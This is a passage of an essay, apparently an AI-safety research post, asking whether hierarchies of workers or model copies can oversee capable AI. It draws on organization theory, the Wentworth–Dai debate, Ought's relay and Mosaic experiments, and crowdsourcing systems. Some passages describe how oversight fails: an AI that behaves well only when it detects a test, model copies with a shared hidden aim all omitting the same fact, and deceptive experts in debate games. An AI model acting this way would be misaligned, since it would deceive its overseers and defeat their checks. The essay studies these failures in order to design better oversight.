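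This is the best argument in organization theory for the hopeful view, since it builds reliable judgment out of unreliable parts. But like voting, it requires the reviewers' errors to be independent. If all 216 reviewers overlook the backdoor in a computer design, all of them will approve it. Sah and Stiglitz also leave out delay and communication errors. Their reviewers pass on only a one-word verdict, which is the extreme case of uncertainty absorption, so the person at the top learns nothing about the reasons for it.

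*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) adds that an organization's structure affects the mistakes individual members make as well as how those mistakes combine. For instance, a reviewer may read the plan less carefully if she knows that someone else will check it after her.

An oversight tree has to carry warnings as well as approvals, and a structure that is strict about one can be bad for the other. Suppose a warning reaches the official only if six coordinators in a row pass it on. If each passes on 80% of real warnings and 20% of false ones, almost no false alarms reach her, but about three quarters of the real warnings are lost too. If she instead let every reader write to her directly, a million readers with a false-alarm rate of just 1% would send her 10,000 false alarms.

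## How much of the loss comes from conflicting interests

In 2022, John Wentworth cited the failures of companies as evidence against HCH. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI safety debates, objected that people in companies want different things, while copies of one person might not. If companies lose most of their information and effort because employees pursue their own interests, HCH's tree of copies should do much better. But the copies will have the same trouble as companies if the main difficulty is getting knowledge from one mind to another.

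### What a shared goal would fix

Dai based his objection on economic theories of why firms exist. In his reading, nearly all the inefficiency in these theories depends on people having different interests. Without that assumption, most transaction costs disappear, such as the costs of bargaining and enforcing agreements. It is then hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist, when everyone could work as an independent contractor.

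Wentworth had read some of the same theory but concluded that the main limit was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution led to a result. Suppose the tram line opens a year late, and the city wants to know whether the surveyor, the manufacturer or the electrical contractor caused the delay. Each has a motive to blame the others. But even if all three sincerely tried to find the cause, they might fail because each saw only part of the work.

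Wentworth also pointed out that prices carry information, which makes them useful even among people who share a goal. Another participant in the discussion gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. Nobody was cheating and the housemates trusted one another to be honest, but they still spent hours every week negotiating which risks each could take. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and this greatly reduced the negotiating.

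Dai accepted the example but noted that people with different interests also distort prices, so they miss some trades that would benefit both sides. He added that work that is merely detailed and costly is not a big problem for a tree with unlimited free labor, though no real overseer has such a tree.

Dai's description of the theory was too sweeping. In their 1972 team theory, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner assumed that all members of an organization share one objective, and studied what each should find out and tell the others. John Geanakoplos and Paul Milgrom later built a model of this kind in which communication causes delay. They found that the best hierarchy has a limited size, because the benefit of adding coordinators eventually falls to zero.

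Other models support Dai by showing that conflict adds losses. In *Organizational diseconomies of scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990), employees profit from knowing things that their employer doesn't. The employer can recover some of this profit only by distorting their pay, which makes the firm less efficient, and the loss is greater in longer hierarchies. Dessein and Holden (2021) model managers who enjoy power and therefore make too many decisions themselves, which leads to smaller firms with fewer layers. If such conflicts are why real companies avoid tall hierarchies, a tall tree of copies might work where a tall company would not.

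Theory can therefore produce either kind of loss, but it doesn't show which is larger in practice. Wentworth pointed to the coordination problems in the small startups where he had worked. He admitted that people there slightly misrepresented who deserved credit, but he thought they did so by reflex and that imitations of people would have the same reflex. For instance, a worker might blame a subquestion elsewhere in the tree when an answer turned out to be wrong. He also suspected that most people believe an organization of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are mistaken, since the members of real bureaucracies are mostly ordinary people.

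### What subordinates leave out

Research on reporting within companies gives Dai some support. William Read (1962) asked managers and their superiors about the problems the managers faced, and treated agreement between them as a sign of accurate reporting. Managers keen on promotion agreed less with their superiors, especially if they didn't trust them. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts (1974) found in laboratory experiments that people were more willing to send favorable than unfavorable information upward, and that trust again made a difference. John Athanassiades (1973) linked distorted reports to insecurity as well as ambition.

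People also hold back bad news when their careers are not at stake. In an experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970), participants had to tell a stranger to call home about some good or bad news. They were more likely to pass on the full message when the news was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Removing competition from a tree therefore might not remove the effect. A model that learned from human writing might have picked up the same reluctance.

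In *Types of Upward Communication and Organizational Characteristics in Japanese Firms*, Kato, Numagami and colleagues (2013) surveyed middle managers in 137 business units of 21 firms and found that bad news travelled upward better than ideas about strategy. On average, the managers estimated that the head of their unit received 51% of what they knew about the strategy the unit should follow, and knew 73% of the bad news that he or she ought to know. One would expect the reverse if fear were the main reason for silence in companies. Units with more layers between the managers and the head passed on fewer strategic ideas, but the number of layers made no clear difference to bad news.

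A plausible explanation is that the head has little time and the people in between drop whatever seems least urgent, which is more often an idea than a broken machine. Information can be lost this way even when no one's interests conflict. But the percentages are guesses by people who couldn't see what had reached the head. The two questions are also not quite comparable, because a head doesn't need to hear every idea.

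The survey also casts doubt on the popular remedy of having heads who are willing to listen. Such heads received somewhat more ideas but no more bad news. Staff reported bad news more readily when their head had influence elsewhere in the company and when they relied on a formal plan. Kato and colleagues suggest that people may need discipline as well as encouragement to report problems. An overseer can impose some of this discipline by requiring every worker to list problems in a fixed part of the report.

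A manager can also have too favorable a picture of her company without anyone hiding anything from her. *The Hierarchical Erosion Effect* (Gibson, Birkinshaw and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 4,243 employees in 38 business units, at four levels from senior managers to staff who managed nobody. The employees rated practices such as recruiting, performance appraisal and incentive pay. Senior and middle managers gave similar ratings, but the ratings fell clearly at each level below them. After adjustment for differences between companies, an employee's level accounted for between 2% and 8% of the variation in ratings, depending on the practice.

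Gibson and colleagues attribute the pattern to how strongly people identify with the organization. On a seven-point scale, senior managers averaged 4.76 for putting the organization's interests above their own and their group's, and staff who managed nobody averaged 4.12. People who identify strongly with a group tend to discount bad news about it, so this would be a conflict of loyalties as much as of interests. Some of the gap in ratings may also have a simpler explanation. It was widest for incentive pay, which people at the bottom may rate lower because they get less of it.

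The gap was smaller in units whose executives shared strategic information with the lower levels. This is a difficulty for factored cognition, which deliberately keeps such information from most workers. Identical copies would start with the same attitudes, but a copy that has seen only complaints about a project may judge it more harshly than one that has seen only its goals.

### A company in the laboratory

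Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019), in *Communication and behavior in organizations*, ran an experiment in Mexico City that distinguished bad reports from good reports that someone used badly, which surveys can't easily do. Two players each ran a division of an imaginary company. In every round, each player saw a random number between −1 and 1 that stood for the needs of her own division. She reported a number to the other player, truthfully or not, and then chose another number as her decision.

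A player lost points if her decision differed from her division's needs, and also if it differed from the other player's decision. In the version where coordination mattered most, she lost

(own decision − own needs)² + 3 × (own decision − other's decision)².

Suppose one division needs 0.8 and the other needs 0. If each player considers only her own division, each loses 3 × 0.8², or 1.92 points. If both choose 0.4, each loses only 0.16. They have to learn each other's needs to find this compromise, but each has a reason to exaggerate her own so that the other will move closer to her.

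Some groups had a third player, a coordinator, who received both messages and made both decisions. She earned the average of the two divisions' scores, so she had no reason to favor either one.

The players also guessed the numbers they hadn't seen, and earned more if they guessed well. Their guesses let Evdokimov and Garfagnini measure how much the players had learned from the messages. Communication was close to what theory predicted, but the players made poor use of what they learned. Of the points they lost beyond the theoretical optimum, 94% came from bad decisions and 6% from bad communication.

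Conflicting interests still did harm. The theoretical optimum is calculated for players with these payoffs, so it already includes some of the damage that their conflict does to communication. The coordinator's mistakes are more informative about a tree of honest workers, because she wanted the best result for both divisions. She tailored her decisions too closely to each division's needs and did too little to make them fit together. Players who ran their own divisions made the opposite mistake and matched each other's decisions too closely.

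Evdokimov and Garfagnini noticed that both kinds of player gave too much weight to whatever they were unsure about. The coordinator was unsure about the divisions' needs, and the division heads were unsure about each other's decisions. When everyone could see both divisions' needs in further sessions, the mistakes disappeared on average. A coordinator in an oversight tree can't use this remedy because she hasn't seen the material her subordinates read, so she may combine their reports badly even if every report is honest.

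### Working when nobody is watching

Employees may also do less than they could when no one is looking. In Williamson's model of control loss, employees at each level carry out a fixed fraction *a* of their superior's intentions. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) let that fraction depend on how hard employees choose to work. They concluded that control loss may limit a firm's size if employees know when someone is monitoring them, but that the height of the hierarchy sets no limit if they don't know.

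Suppose a supervisor has ten workers and can watch only one at a time. If they work only when they know she is watching, each works a tenth of the day, and together they produce no more than one diligent worker. If they can't tell when she is watching, she can keep all ten working by making idleness too risky. In a simple version of the model, a worker earns a wage w, which he loses if she catches him idle. If g is what the effort costs him and p is the chance that she checks, he works as long as

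w × p ≥ g.

With ten workers, p is 1/10, so each must earn at least ten times g. More generally, if there are s workers, each must earn gs and the total wage bill is gs². If each worker produces an amount worth V, the team brings in

sV − gs²

after wages. The best team size is V/2g, and such a team brings in V²/4g. This is more than a single worker's V whenever V is greater than 4g.

For example, let g be 1 and V be 10. The best team has five workers and brings in 25. The owner can then treat each team as a worker who produces 25 and put a higher manager in charge of about twelve teams, which together bring in about 156. Each further level adds more, so the firm can grow without limit. If V is only 3, the best team brings in less than one person would alone, so the firm never forms. In the model, supervisors also earn more than workers, even if everyone is identical and every job is equally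 hard, because superiors at higher levels have more people to check and so check each one less often.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result because they think it depends on bold extra assumptions, and they cite Camacho and White's *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size* (1981) as a mathematical refutation. According to a review in Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, Qian's *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (1994) combined Williamson's model with Calvo and Wellisz's and found that profit keeps rising as the firm grows. In Goubko and Mishin's own model, the product needs a contribution from every worker, as an answer from an oversight tree often does. Whether the firm has a maximum size in that model depends on how quickly a manager's work gets harder as her unit grows.

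This dispute matters less than it seems for a tree of honest workers. Surprise inspections can get a lazy worker to read page 40 of the tram plan, but they wouldn't have helped in that case because the reader of page 40 wasn't lazy. An overseer who can't be sure that her workers are honest should still take the condition about monitoring seriously, because an AI system that can tell a test from real work is like a worker who knows when his supervisor is in the room.

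### When the supervisor knows less

Watching someone work is of limited use to a supervisor who can't tell good work from bad. The sociologist Max Weber saw this problem in government, and compared a politician in charge of trained officials to a dilettante facing experts. The politician has the right to overrule the officials but seldom knows when she should, because they know the files and the rules better than she does. They can increase this advantage by keeping what they know secret.

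Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A principal and an agent consider several projects that look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one would be very bad for the principal. If the principal learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent learns enough, she approves the project he likes best, because choosing blindly could be worse. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal still has formal authority.

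Let E be the chance that the principal is informed and e the chance that the agent is. Let α be the value to her of the agent's favorite project, as a share of what her own favorite would bring. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect to get

E + (1 − E) × e × α

of the best possible result. The table shows two officials who each understand 20% of the decisions they make. One has a knowledgeable adviser who wants something rather different, and the other has a less knowledgeable adviser who wants nearly the same thing as she does.

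| | Knowledgeable adviser, different aims | Less knowledgeable adviser, similar aims |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the adviser is informed (e) | 90% | 50% |
| Value of his favorite project to the official (α) | 50% | 90% |
| Result, as a share of the best possible | 56% | 56% |
| Lost because neither is informed | 8% | 40% |
| Lost because their aims differ | 36% | 4% |

Both officials get the same result for nearly opposite reasons, so someone who sees only how well an organization performs can't tell how much it would gain if everyone in it shared a goal. The poor record of large organizations therefore can't settle the argument between Dai and Wentworth.

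The model also shows when an expert will help his supervisor understand the work. Suppose the agent knows something that would make it easier for the principal to investigate. If she becomes informed, she will choose her own favorite project, which gives him a share β of the benefit he would get from his. If she doesn't, he has a chance e of finding his own favorite and getting her to approve it. He therefore tells her what he knows only if

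β > e.

An agent who finds his favorite project half the time will share the information if the principal's choice gives him more than half of his best result. If he finds it 95% of the time, that threshold rises to 95%. So the more capable the agent is, the more closely his interests must match the principal's before he will be open with her. This is a problem for oversight, which matters most when the system is very capable. If the principal let the agent decide, he would have no reason to hide information from her, but she could no longer overrule him.

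The more subordinates a supervisor has, the less she can investigate each proposal, and the more often she approves one she would have rejected if she had known more. Aghion and Tirole point out that a company can still benefit from overloading her, because subordinates try harder to find good projects when she interferes less.

In the basic model, the principal can reasonably approve proposals she doesn't understand only because the agent's favorite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. An overseer of an AI system has no such guarantee. Aghion and Tirole add that if the agent might favor projects that would harm the principal, she can refuse to approve anything until he rules those projects out. This works only if he can give her evidence she can verify. In the tram example, the official can check a claim about page 40 by reading the page, but she has no equally simple way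 to check a claim that the plan has no hidden costs.

Legislators have another way of supervising people who know more than they do. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to inspect decisions, complain and go to court, and steps in when someone raises the alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms because they take less of its members' time. Observers who looked only for patrols had wrongly concluded that Congress was neglecting its duty.

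The official could patrol the tram plan by reading five random pages. She would have a 5% chance of reading page 40, and about a 0.2% chance of reading both page 40 and page 71. Or she could set up a fire alarm by publishing the plan. If she then set aside city money for the northern depot, the manufacturer might keep quiet about its promise to pay, but a rival that had lost the contract would have good reason to point out page 40.

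The conflict of interests helps her here because it gives someone a motive to look for what she missed. Honest workers might look just as hard if she asked them to, but they wouldn't have the rival's knowledge of the tram business. A serious weakness of fire alarms is that someone outside has to notice the problem in time. A backdoor in a computer design may harm nobody until an attacker uses it.

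### Honest copies and dishonest ones

A tree of identical workers who all share the overseer's goal would avoid some of these losses completely, but would keep others.

| Source of loss | What happens among honest copies |
|---|---|
| Slanting reports to win promotion or protect a budget | Disappears |
| Working only when someone is watching | Disappears |
| Making too many decisions because of a taste for power | Disappears |
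| Reluctance to deliver bad news | Remains if the copies have learned the human habit |
| Different views of the same work at different levels | Shrinks, but remains where copies have seen different material |
| Misusing reports because of uncertainty | Remains |
| Being unable to tell whose work caused a failure | Remains |
| Leaving out something that nobody knew was relevant | Remains |

Nobody has measured the relative sizes of these losses in real organizations, but the ones that remain without conflicting interests are not small. Even the speakers whom Graeber and colleagues paid to relay forecasts faithfully lost most of the information about reliability in a single step. Dai is right that companies are a biased sample. A tree of honest copies should do better than a ministry of the same size, but the page 40 mistake would happen in both.

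The table also assumes more than identical workers, since copies can still have conflicting interests. If only one of two copies of an ambitious official can be promoted, each wants to be the one. Rohin Shah expected less office politics among identical agents even if they had human desires. He mainly hoped for a model that simply tries to do its task, and he said that training one was probably the hard part.

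Copies of a model can also share a goal that the overseer doesn't. In a ministry, rival departments may be glad to expose a failure that another department hides. Copies with a shared hidden aim would have no such rivalry. Every reader might omit the same inconvenient fact and every coordinator might approve the omission. The overseer would then see a hundred reports that agree, and having more copies check one another's work would not help her.

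An overseer who splits up a task because she doesn't know whether an AI system is honest can't assume that its copies are honest. She could use copies of a weaker model that she trusts more, but they may miss what a more capable system has hidden. The method has to work even when someone is trying to defeat it, which is why some experiments on checking arguments include an expert assigned to mislead the judge.

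## What happened when people produced answers in small pieces

In 2018, Ought began running experiments of the kind Christiano had proposed to Yudkowsky. The participants were volunteers who wanted their group to succeed, so conflicting interests had little to do with what went wrong. Researchers who study crowd work, in which many strangers do small paid tasks online, had already been running similar experiments for years, with better results.

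### Ten minutes per programmer

In a relay, each player works on a programming problem for ten minutes, writes down what the next player needs to know, and leaves. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's coauthors, came up with the idea. He thought building the part of an app that users see would take him less than twice as long in ten-minute turns, because the steps come in an obvious order, but he doubted that any number of ten-minute copies of himself could turn a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

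From September to November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to play. Their problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Players in the relay shared a document for notes and a window for code, and the chain ended when someone computed the right answer.

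The players started 40 problems, and 25 of these got chains of more than five people. In 48 hours of work, they solved four.

Ought estimated that a single capable player could have solved all 40 problems in 13 to 60 hours. The relay looks very wasteful by comparison, partly because many problems got too little time. The 48 hours averaged 72 minutes per problem, or about seven turns, and a few long chains took up many of the turns. Ought also pointed out that players differed greatly in skill and that some could not have solved the problems alone. Nobody rigorously compared relay teams with people working alone, so Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at this kind of puzzle.

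The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers. The goal was to count the numbers below a certain size that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighboring digits always differ by one. The players' program tracked which digits each number had used, but one line marked the first digit as unused, so the program would reject 9876543210 as missing a 9. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and Ought thought it was probably why the group didn't get the answer.

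However many players there were, finding the bug required one of them to understand both the puzzle and a long program within ten minutes. A smaller task might have helped. Only one ten-digit number, 9876543210, meets both conditions, so a player asked only to count the ten-digit cases by hand and compare the result with the program's count would have seen that something was wrong. Ought listed tests for parts of a problem among the strategies that seemed to work.

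The notes caused trouble too. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few problems, reading took his full ten minutes. He made the most progress when someone had left him a step he could do without understanding the rest. For example, one group's puzzle about prime numbers required a fast test for whether a number is prime, which he could write in ten minutes. This was a self-contained subtask in the strict sense, but an earlier player had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that the group needed it.

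Players got better at leaving such steps. They labeled their notes so others could see what to skip, and some spent whole turns tidying up. According to Ought, people usually took several turns to realize that they helped the group more by preparing the next player's turn than by trying to make progress themselves.

John Wentworth heard a bleaker account from a participant. In this version, the shared document was mostly useless, and players spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work. Eventually one person, supposedly the same one most of the time, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought the story basically matched Ought's own report. Both accounts describe messy notes, but Ought also described players who built on each other's work. For example, one chain solved a puzzle called Prize Strings in three turns. The relay also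 solved only four problems in total, so one person can't have solved many of them alone.

Rohin Shah had predicted much of this before anyone played. Shlegeris's original example was a puzzle that asks for the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes, and he was fairly confident that he could solve it alone in five hours. Shah expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long, which would mean over 250 hours and 1,500 players. He guessed that the relay would never finish unless it happened to include a player who could solve the puzzle in under ten minutes. He was more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes, but even there he thought the fifth player might well ignore the first four, work out the answer, and leave instructions for later players to carry out.

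The cubes puzzle shows why such a player matters. Two numbers are arrangements of the same digits if sorting their digits gives the same result. Anyone who sees this can write a short program that sorts the digits of each cube and counts how often each result comes up, checking fewer than 10,000 cubes. Until someone sees it, the players have little to hand over to each other. On the hopeful view, this insight is itself a chain of smaller ones, but the players would have to write down half-formed ideas that they might not recognize as progress.

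### Ninety seconds per question

Ought's other experiments of late 2018 were closer to HCH. It ran seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, software that arranges questions and subquestions in a tree. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one workspace at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer its question or pass subquestions to others.

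A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split into small pieces, which is at least six times as long and perhaps more than 24 times. If several people worked on the question during those hours, the total labor increased by even more. The sessions were too short for such questions, and participants finished only a few of those they attempted. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time.

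Some of the delay came from Ought's rules. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer a limit on how much people could read and write in each workspace, such as 400 characters. The participants also hadn't agreed on how to behave. For example, they weren't sure whether to use all the time a coordinator had given them or hand back what they didn't need. Ought had planned to have human managers assign the work, but this was harder than expected, so a program did it instead.

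In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting up the work of producing an answer (factored generation) to splitting up the work of checking one (factored evaluation). A few experiments had convinced its staff that splitting any interestingly complex task takes an extremely large tree of subquestions. They could avoid building the whole tree by using "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who answered whole branches at once. But someone still has to decide which branches to build in full. If an opponent picks the branches where splitting is most likely to fail, the experiment is close to factored evaluation.

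Ought also saw no point in rebuilding piece by piece what an expert or a trained model can already do in one go, and it expected checking to be easier than producing in many cases. It thought examples of good work were not enough for training, because a model that can't copy an example exactly also needs to know which deviations are worse than others. Ought dropped factored generation because it was expensive and another approach looked more useful, without having shown that people can't do it.

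### Crowds that edit and write

Crowd workers have managed to split tasks that seem harder than an SAT question. Many of them find work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a market for tasks that usually take a few seconds to a few minutes. In February 2010, the most common payment there was three cents per task.

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2015) describes a word processor, first presented in 2010, that sends a writer's paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers to be shortened or proofread. When the editing tasks were open-ended, about 30% of the results were poor. One worker, asked to proofread a passage full of mistakes, corrected a single letter in the only word that a browser would have underlined. Another, asked to reword a phrase, put in ten synonyms for one word. Bernstein and colleagues therefore divided the work into three stages.

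1. Up to ten workers each mark at least one passage that could be shorter. The software keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked.
2. Three to five other workers rewrite each passage. They can read the whole paragraph but can change only the sentences that contain the marked passage.
3. Three to five new workers vote against rewrites that contain errors or change the meaning.

The crowd shortened five texts, ranging from a blog post to a technical paper, to 78–90% of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. When proofreading, it found 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29 of them, although 45% of individual suggestions were ungrammatical. Microsoft Word's checker found 15 errors. Bernstein and colleagues didn't compare the crowd with a single human editor.

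Voting helped less with shortening. Of 126 suggestions, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters rejected 19 of these along with 15 good ones, and the share of ungrammatical suggestions fell from 29% to 20%.

Some mistakes appeared only when two acceptable edits were combined. A sentence in the technical text described two parts of a key and named each in parentheses. One worker cut a name and another cut a description, so the two halves of the sentence no longer matched. Both workers could read the whole paragraph, but neither could know what the other would cut. Kittur (2015), in a commentary on the work, called this an important limitation. Quality can suffer when a change affects a large area, or separate places that are related. Wordy paragraphs mostly avoid this problem because they are nearly decomposable, meaning a worker can usually trim one phrase without affecting the next.

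Aniket Kittur's group at Carnegie Mellon University had built a more ambitious system, CrowdForge, in 2011. It left part of the splitting to the workers. For an article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline. Other workers each supplied a single fact, with its source, for one heading, and for each heading another worker turned the facts into a paragraph. The software then placed the paragraphs one after another. The group produced five articles this way, with an average of 36 small tasks and a cost of $3.26 per article. For comparison, it paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone.

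Fifteen workers rated each article on five-point scales. The split articles averaged 4.01, the solo articles 3.75, and the city's page on Simple English Wikipedia 3.95. The split articles were also longer and varied less in quality. This experiment gives the most direct evidence of any here that split work can beat a person working alone. But the difference is small, and a solo writer who gets three dollars for an entire article has little reason to work hard on it. The researchers also commissioned a table comparing family cars, which took 54 small tasks and cost $3.70. They offered more than that for one person to make such a table alone, but nobody did.

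One of the five articles had a bad outline, which caused problems in every later step. The group tested a remedy on outlines for an article about an oil spill. Twenty workers each wrote an outline, and twenty others each combined three of these into a new one. When other workers compared the two kinds, they chose the combined outline 61% of the time. This result somewhat supports comparing several ways of splitting a question. Asking several workers also brings in more ideas. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), which analyzed 107 papers, describes this redundancy as a common way to get diverse responses from crowds and language models.

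In a harder test of CrowdForge, two journalists helped the researchers use it to turn a scientific paper about hit songs into a news article. Workers given the whole paper couldn't identify its most important finding. They did better with only the abstract and an example of a good opening from another article. The full job took 262 contributions and cost about $100. A panel that included a journalist and the paper's first author rated the openings between 1.25 and 6.25 out of 7, but no description of the research method scored above 4.4. None of the openings or descriptions mentioned an important finding, that it was highly unpredictable which songs became popular. The paper's first author said many professional reporters had missed it too.

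### When nobody has to hand anything over

In most of these studies, splitting a task also meant passing it between strangers. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues separated the two in *Break It Down* (2015) by having the same person do all the pieces. Each of the 110 participants did one kind of task both whole and in pieces. Some added up ten prices on a receipt, some sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, and some transcribed half a minute of speech. In the split version of the receipt task, participants saw one price at a time and entered a running total after each.

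The tasks took longer when split into pieces, by about 42 seconds for the receipt. Transcription was hardly slower, probably because people were already pausing the recording as they typed. People made fewer mistakes when working in pieces, and 77% of them preferred it. Cheng and colleagues think the extra steps helped because participants wrote down what they would otherwise have kept in their heads.

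Cheng and colleagues also interrupted some of the tasks eight times with small sums. The interruptions slowed people down when they were adding up a whole receipt, but made little difference when they added it up in pieces. This fits Simon's parable of the watchmakers, although the evidence across all three tasks was weak. The experiment suggests that small steps don't by themselves harm the quality of simple work. The relay's players also had to take over a stranger's half-finished work, whereas someone who has just entered a running total already knows what it means.

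Kittur's group built another system, the Knowledge Accelerator, to test whether strangers can produce something coherent when none of them sees the whole. Chen (2020) explains in *The Knowledge Accelerator* that earlier systems for complex work relied on a few people to keep the big picture in mind. This one used software to build the structure of an article from workers' small contributions. The questions it tackled included "How do I unclog my bathroom drain?" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016). The resulting articles compared well with the top web pages on the same subjects, and their ratings approached or exceeded those of carefully edited sources.

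A guide to unclogging drains can be useful even if its parts barely depend on one another, since plungers and drain cleaner are separate remedies. But missing a single page can make the answer to the tram official's question wrong.

### When the plan has to change

Stories are harder to split, because a change in one scene may require changes everywhere else. In *Mechanical Novel* (Kim, Sterman and colleagues, 2016), crowd workers read the draft and agreed on a goal for the whole story, then divided that goal into small edits, and repeated the cycle. Their stories were better than those produced by workers who simply improved the text one after another. Unlike most workers in factored cognition, they knew the purpose of their edits.

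A system called Turkomatic had the crowd plan the work as well as do it. Workers split a task into steps, and other workers split those steps further if necessary. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tasks succeeded when the person who requested the work edited the crowd's plan. Otherwise the workers had to plan with only a limited understanding of what she wanted. Wentworth's business owner and her lawyer have the same problem. Turkomatic's solution works for an overseer who can recognize a bad plan.

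Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied 22 workers in six online teams doing web development projects. Each team followed a workflow, which is a plan that divides a project into tasks in advance. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often kept them from changing course when the project didn't go as planned. Retelny and colleagues argue that all sufficiently complex work requires such changes, so fixed workflows may never be enough for it. These were case studies, so they don't show how the same workers would have done without a workflow.

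This criticism applies more to fixed workflows than to HCH. A coordinator in a tree can read the first answers before deciding what to ask next, as the official did when she asked which depot page 71 meant. But she can change only her own questions. If a worker three levels down discovers that the original question makes no sense, every coordinator in between has to pass that discovery up.

In *Dropping the Baton*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) studied a related problem with a crowd trying to solve a mystery in a series of steps. Workers' performance depended on the amount and quality of the information they received, and mistakes at one step carried over into the next. Li and colleagues suggest adding a reverse path so that later steps can be used to refine earlier ones.

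Feldman and McInnis (2020) note in *How We Write with Crowds* that some systems have matched the quality of a solo writer, but that this has been difficult even with simpler writing.

### Who made the split

The table compares the main experiments by who split the work, what each worker saw, and whether anyone could check a piece without the rest.

| Experiment | Who split the task | What a worker saw | Checking a single piece |
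|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The players, as they went along | The whole puzzle, with all notes and code | Possible only if someone wrote a test |
| Mosaic | The participants, as they went along | One question and the material passed on with it | No separate check |
| Soylent | Researchers set the stages and workers chose the passages | One paragraph | Other workers voted on each edit |
| CrowdForge's city articles | Researchers set the stages and a worker wrote the outline | One heading, or the facts collected for it | Each fact came with its source |
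| *Break It Down* | Researchers, in advance | One step, though the same person did them all | Each step had a right answer |

Relay players saw more of their task than most crowd workers did, yet got less done. How much context a worker sees seems to matter less than whether she can understand what she needs in the time she has. A Soylent worker needed to understand one paragraph, which takes a minute, while the relay player looking for a bug needed to understand everything 40 people had done.

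The successful crowd systems also had designers who understood the whole task and could tell whether the results were any good. While developing Soylent, Bernstein and colleagues ran dozens of experiments and dealt with more than 10,000 workers. The CrowdForge team tried several ways of getting a news opening before finding one that worked. This supports Shah's point that a good protocol can be worth a lot of effort when many workers will follow it. But an overseer faced with a new kind of plan has no earlier attempts to learn from.

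Ought's participants had only minutes to work out for themselves how to split unfamiliar problems. Oversight will sometimes require this, so the poor results are a reason for concern, but practice might improve them a great deal. Most relay players worked on only a few problems, and the Mosaic sessions totaled seven hours. Ben Goldhaber, who ran the relay, later said it was unclear whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame. Ought had started to run relays with fixed teams but decided not to continue the project.

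Longer turns might also change the outcome. Suppose it takes eight minutes to read the notes on a problem. A player with ten minutes has two left for useful work, while a player with thirty has 22, or eleven times as much. Shah thought he would have been much more optimistic about half-hour turns, even with somewhat harder problems. But with longer turns, an overseer could inspect less of the reasoning.

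Christiano's method only needs a group to beat a single worker with the same short turn, so comparing a relay with one person who works for an hour is also not quite the right test. By that standard, the relay may have succeeded a little, because it solved four problems that Ought expected to take one person at least twenty minutes. But if Wentworth's source was right, a few of those solutions came from one gifted player in one turn, and the group added nothing to them. An experimenter could test whether the group helps by giving one set of programmers ten minutes each on a puzzle with notes from earlier players, and a second set ten minutes each with a blank page.

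## Whether checking splits more easily than producing

A correct Sudoku solution must have every digit from 1 to 9 in each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. An overseer could give each of these 27 groups to a different person, who could check its nine digits without knowing what a Sudoku is. Solving the puzzle is much harder to split, because whether a 5 belongs in one corner can depend on numbers anywhere in the grid.

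Ought switched from factored generation, which needed enormous trees of subtasks, to factored evaluation. In explaining the change, it used Sudoku as an example of work that is easier to check than to do. If a capable AI system can produce the whole answer, only the checking has to be divided.

But it is hard to check the claim that a Sudoku has no solution, because a completed grid can't prove it the way it can prove the opposite. Similarly, an official can check that the manufacturer is paying for the northern depot by reading page 40 of the tram plan, but would have to read all hundred pages to check that nobody is paying for it. Overseers often need to check claims that something doesn't exist, such as the claim that a plan has no hidden flaw.

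The usual remedy is to add an opponent with a motive to find mistakes, like the rival that lost the tram contract. If an adviser tells the official that nobody is paying for the depot, an opponent who has read the whole plan can win by quoting page 40.

### An honest expert and a malicious one

In 2019, Ought tested this idea with a game about music reviews. A judge had to decide, for example, what a Pitchfork reviewer thought of an album. She could read at most 650 characters, about a short paragraph, so she could not read the whole review. Two experts who had read it each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick her into accepting a plausible but wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions before she chose.

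Each question started another game. Both experts answered the question, and a different judge, who could also ask up to six questions, had to decide which answer was honest. Some judges had to choose without asking anything so that the tree of games would end.

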